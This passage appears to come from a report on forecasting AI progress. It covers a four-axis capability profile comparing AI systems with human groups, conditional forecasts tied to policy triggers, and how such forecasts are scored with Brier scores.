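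All the forecasts above give dates for one milestone at a time. A capability profile reports a system's levels in several abilities, so it can show which abilities will arrive first. The OECD's nine indicators form such a profile from ratings. In summer 2026, researchers built one from test data by extending the Epoch index from one axis to four. They also added scores for groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

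People were the reason a single axis failed. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and very badly on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. If one number measures ability, whoever has the higher number should do better on both tests. In the four-axis version, the expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the abilities of the person or model, the four a's measure how much the test draws on each ability, and d is the test's difficulty. The guessing floor g is 0.25 for an exam with four options per question. Suppose a person has an ability of 2 on puzzles and −1 on science, and a model has the reverse. A puzzle test has no guessing, a difficulty of 0, and a weight of 1 on puzzle ability alone. The person scores 88% on it and the model 27%. On a matching science test, the scores are reversed.

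The researchers named the axes after the tests that depend on them most. The table gives their results from late August 2026.

| Axis | Typical tests | Best AI systems | If the recent trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Above average adults, below experts | Expert level by spring 2027, top human performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, hard mathematics | Above every human group | Already passed |
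| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, paid remote work | About level with skilled generalists | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly solved tests | Not measured recently | No forecast |

To make these forecasts, the researchers found the best system to date on each axis, fitted a line to the last 18 months of records and extended it to each human level. They repeated this for many plausible sets of abilities, which produced ranges of crossing dates that were several years wide at 95% confidence.

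Four axes predicted held-out scores far better than one, improving a logarithmic measure of accuracy by about 1,000 points, with a margin of 33. Much of the gain probably comes from including people, since Zhu found that extra dimensions helped only slightly when predicting AI models' scores. So the four-axis version is most useful for comparing AI with people, as forecasts of human-level AI must do, and less useful for ranking AI models against each other.

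However, only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated fits produced different axes without extra assumptions. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that new models in a family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten fits placed the human groups differently, with AI still below average adults in fluid intelligence but close to passing every human group in agentic capabilities. On the science axis, every model since 2023 scored above all the human groups, but this probably reflects how much the models can recall more than their ability to do research.

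Forecasters can still use a profile to estimate a date for a milestone that requires several abilities. If a job needs agentic skills at the level of an expert committee and puzzle-solving at the level of the top human performers, the central forecast can't be earlier than mid-2028, the later of the two dates. It should probably be somewhat later, because a delay on either axis would delay the milestone. The four-axis formula isn't suited to calculating such a date directly, because it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a test required every ability at once, but the calculation did not converge.

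This method forecasts capability on several axes instead of a single scale, but it still mostly assumes a single curve for each, because it extends one recent trend per axis.

### Conditional forecasts

Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, so that officials can see how their choices might affect the outcome. A conditional forecast has the form "if X happens by 2028, then Y has this chance of happening". Suppose a forecaster gives full automation of coding by 2030 a 70% chance if AI can complete two-month software projects by the end of 2028, and 20% if it can't. If the forecaster gives the condition a 50% chance, the overall forecast is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. A second forecaster who accepts the same conditional probabilities but gives the condition only a 10% chance would get 25%. Both know in advance that finding out whether AI can complete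 such projects by the end of 2028 would bring their forecasts together.

The condition can also trigger a change of plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI can by itself complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be close, since at the current pace METR's longest time horizon would reach two working weeks by early spring 2027, though only at a 50% success rate.

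A simulation can produce conditional forecasts by discarding the runs that don't match an observation. Lifland and colleagues used METR's report to estimate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. When they kept only the runs that matched this speed in November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied that the acceleration was growing more slowly. But filtering depends on the model being roughly right, and even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times, so the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons.

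Forecasts that are conditional on policy need extra care. Governments might sign a treaty to slow AI only if they saw it advancing dangerously fast. Superintelligence by 2035 could then be more likely in futures with a treaty than in futures without one, even if every treaty delayed it. To help an official decide, a forecast has to estimate what would change if governments signed a treaty under otherwise identical conditions.

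### Scoring forecasts with several futures

A forecast with several futures can still be right or wrong, because it gives probabilities for events that people can check. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows the scores for three forecasts of a milestone arriving by the end of 2030.

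| Forecast | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Confident: 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mixture: 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Sceptical: 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The mixture never gets the best score on a single event, but exaggerating wouldn't help the forecaster. Someone who believes 60% expects an average score of 0.24 from publishing 60% and 0.33 from publishing 90%, where lower is better. Showing whether 60% was the right number takes many resolved forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues note the field lacks.

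Forecasters can get results sooner by scoring intermediate predictions. The AI Futures Model predicts uplift and the pace of research as well as milestones, so its forecasters learned within three months that they had given very little probability to the acceleration METR reported. Grades should list each measure separately. Second Thoughts notes that when the AI Futures Project put progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its estimate for uplift was only 17% of the prediction, while revenue was at 80%. In August the AI Futures Project explained that the uplift grade was low partly because it had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario. A grade can therefore change years later without any new prediction or event.

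Profiles are best scored against test results rather than by their positions on the axes, because the axes shift whenever researchers add data. Scoring can also show that predicted ranges are wider than necessary. When the four-axis index's model was checked against existing scores, too many fell near the middle of its predicted ranges.

A conditional forecast can be checked only if its condition is met. If no government slows AI development, for example, nobody will learn whether forecasts of what a slowdown would achieve were accurate. Forecasters can partly make up for this by asking about smaller steps, such as how much a 14-day wait before using a new model changes the pace of one company's research.
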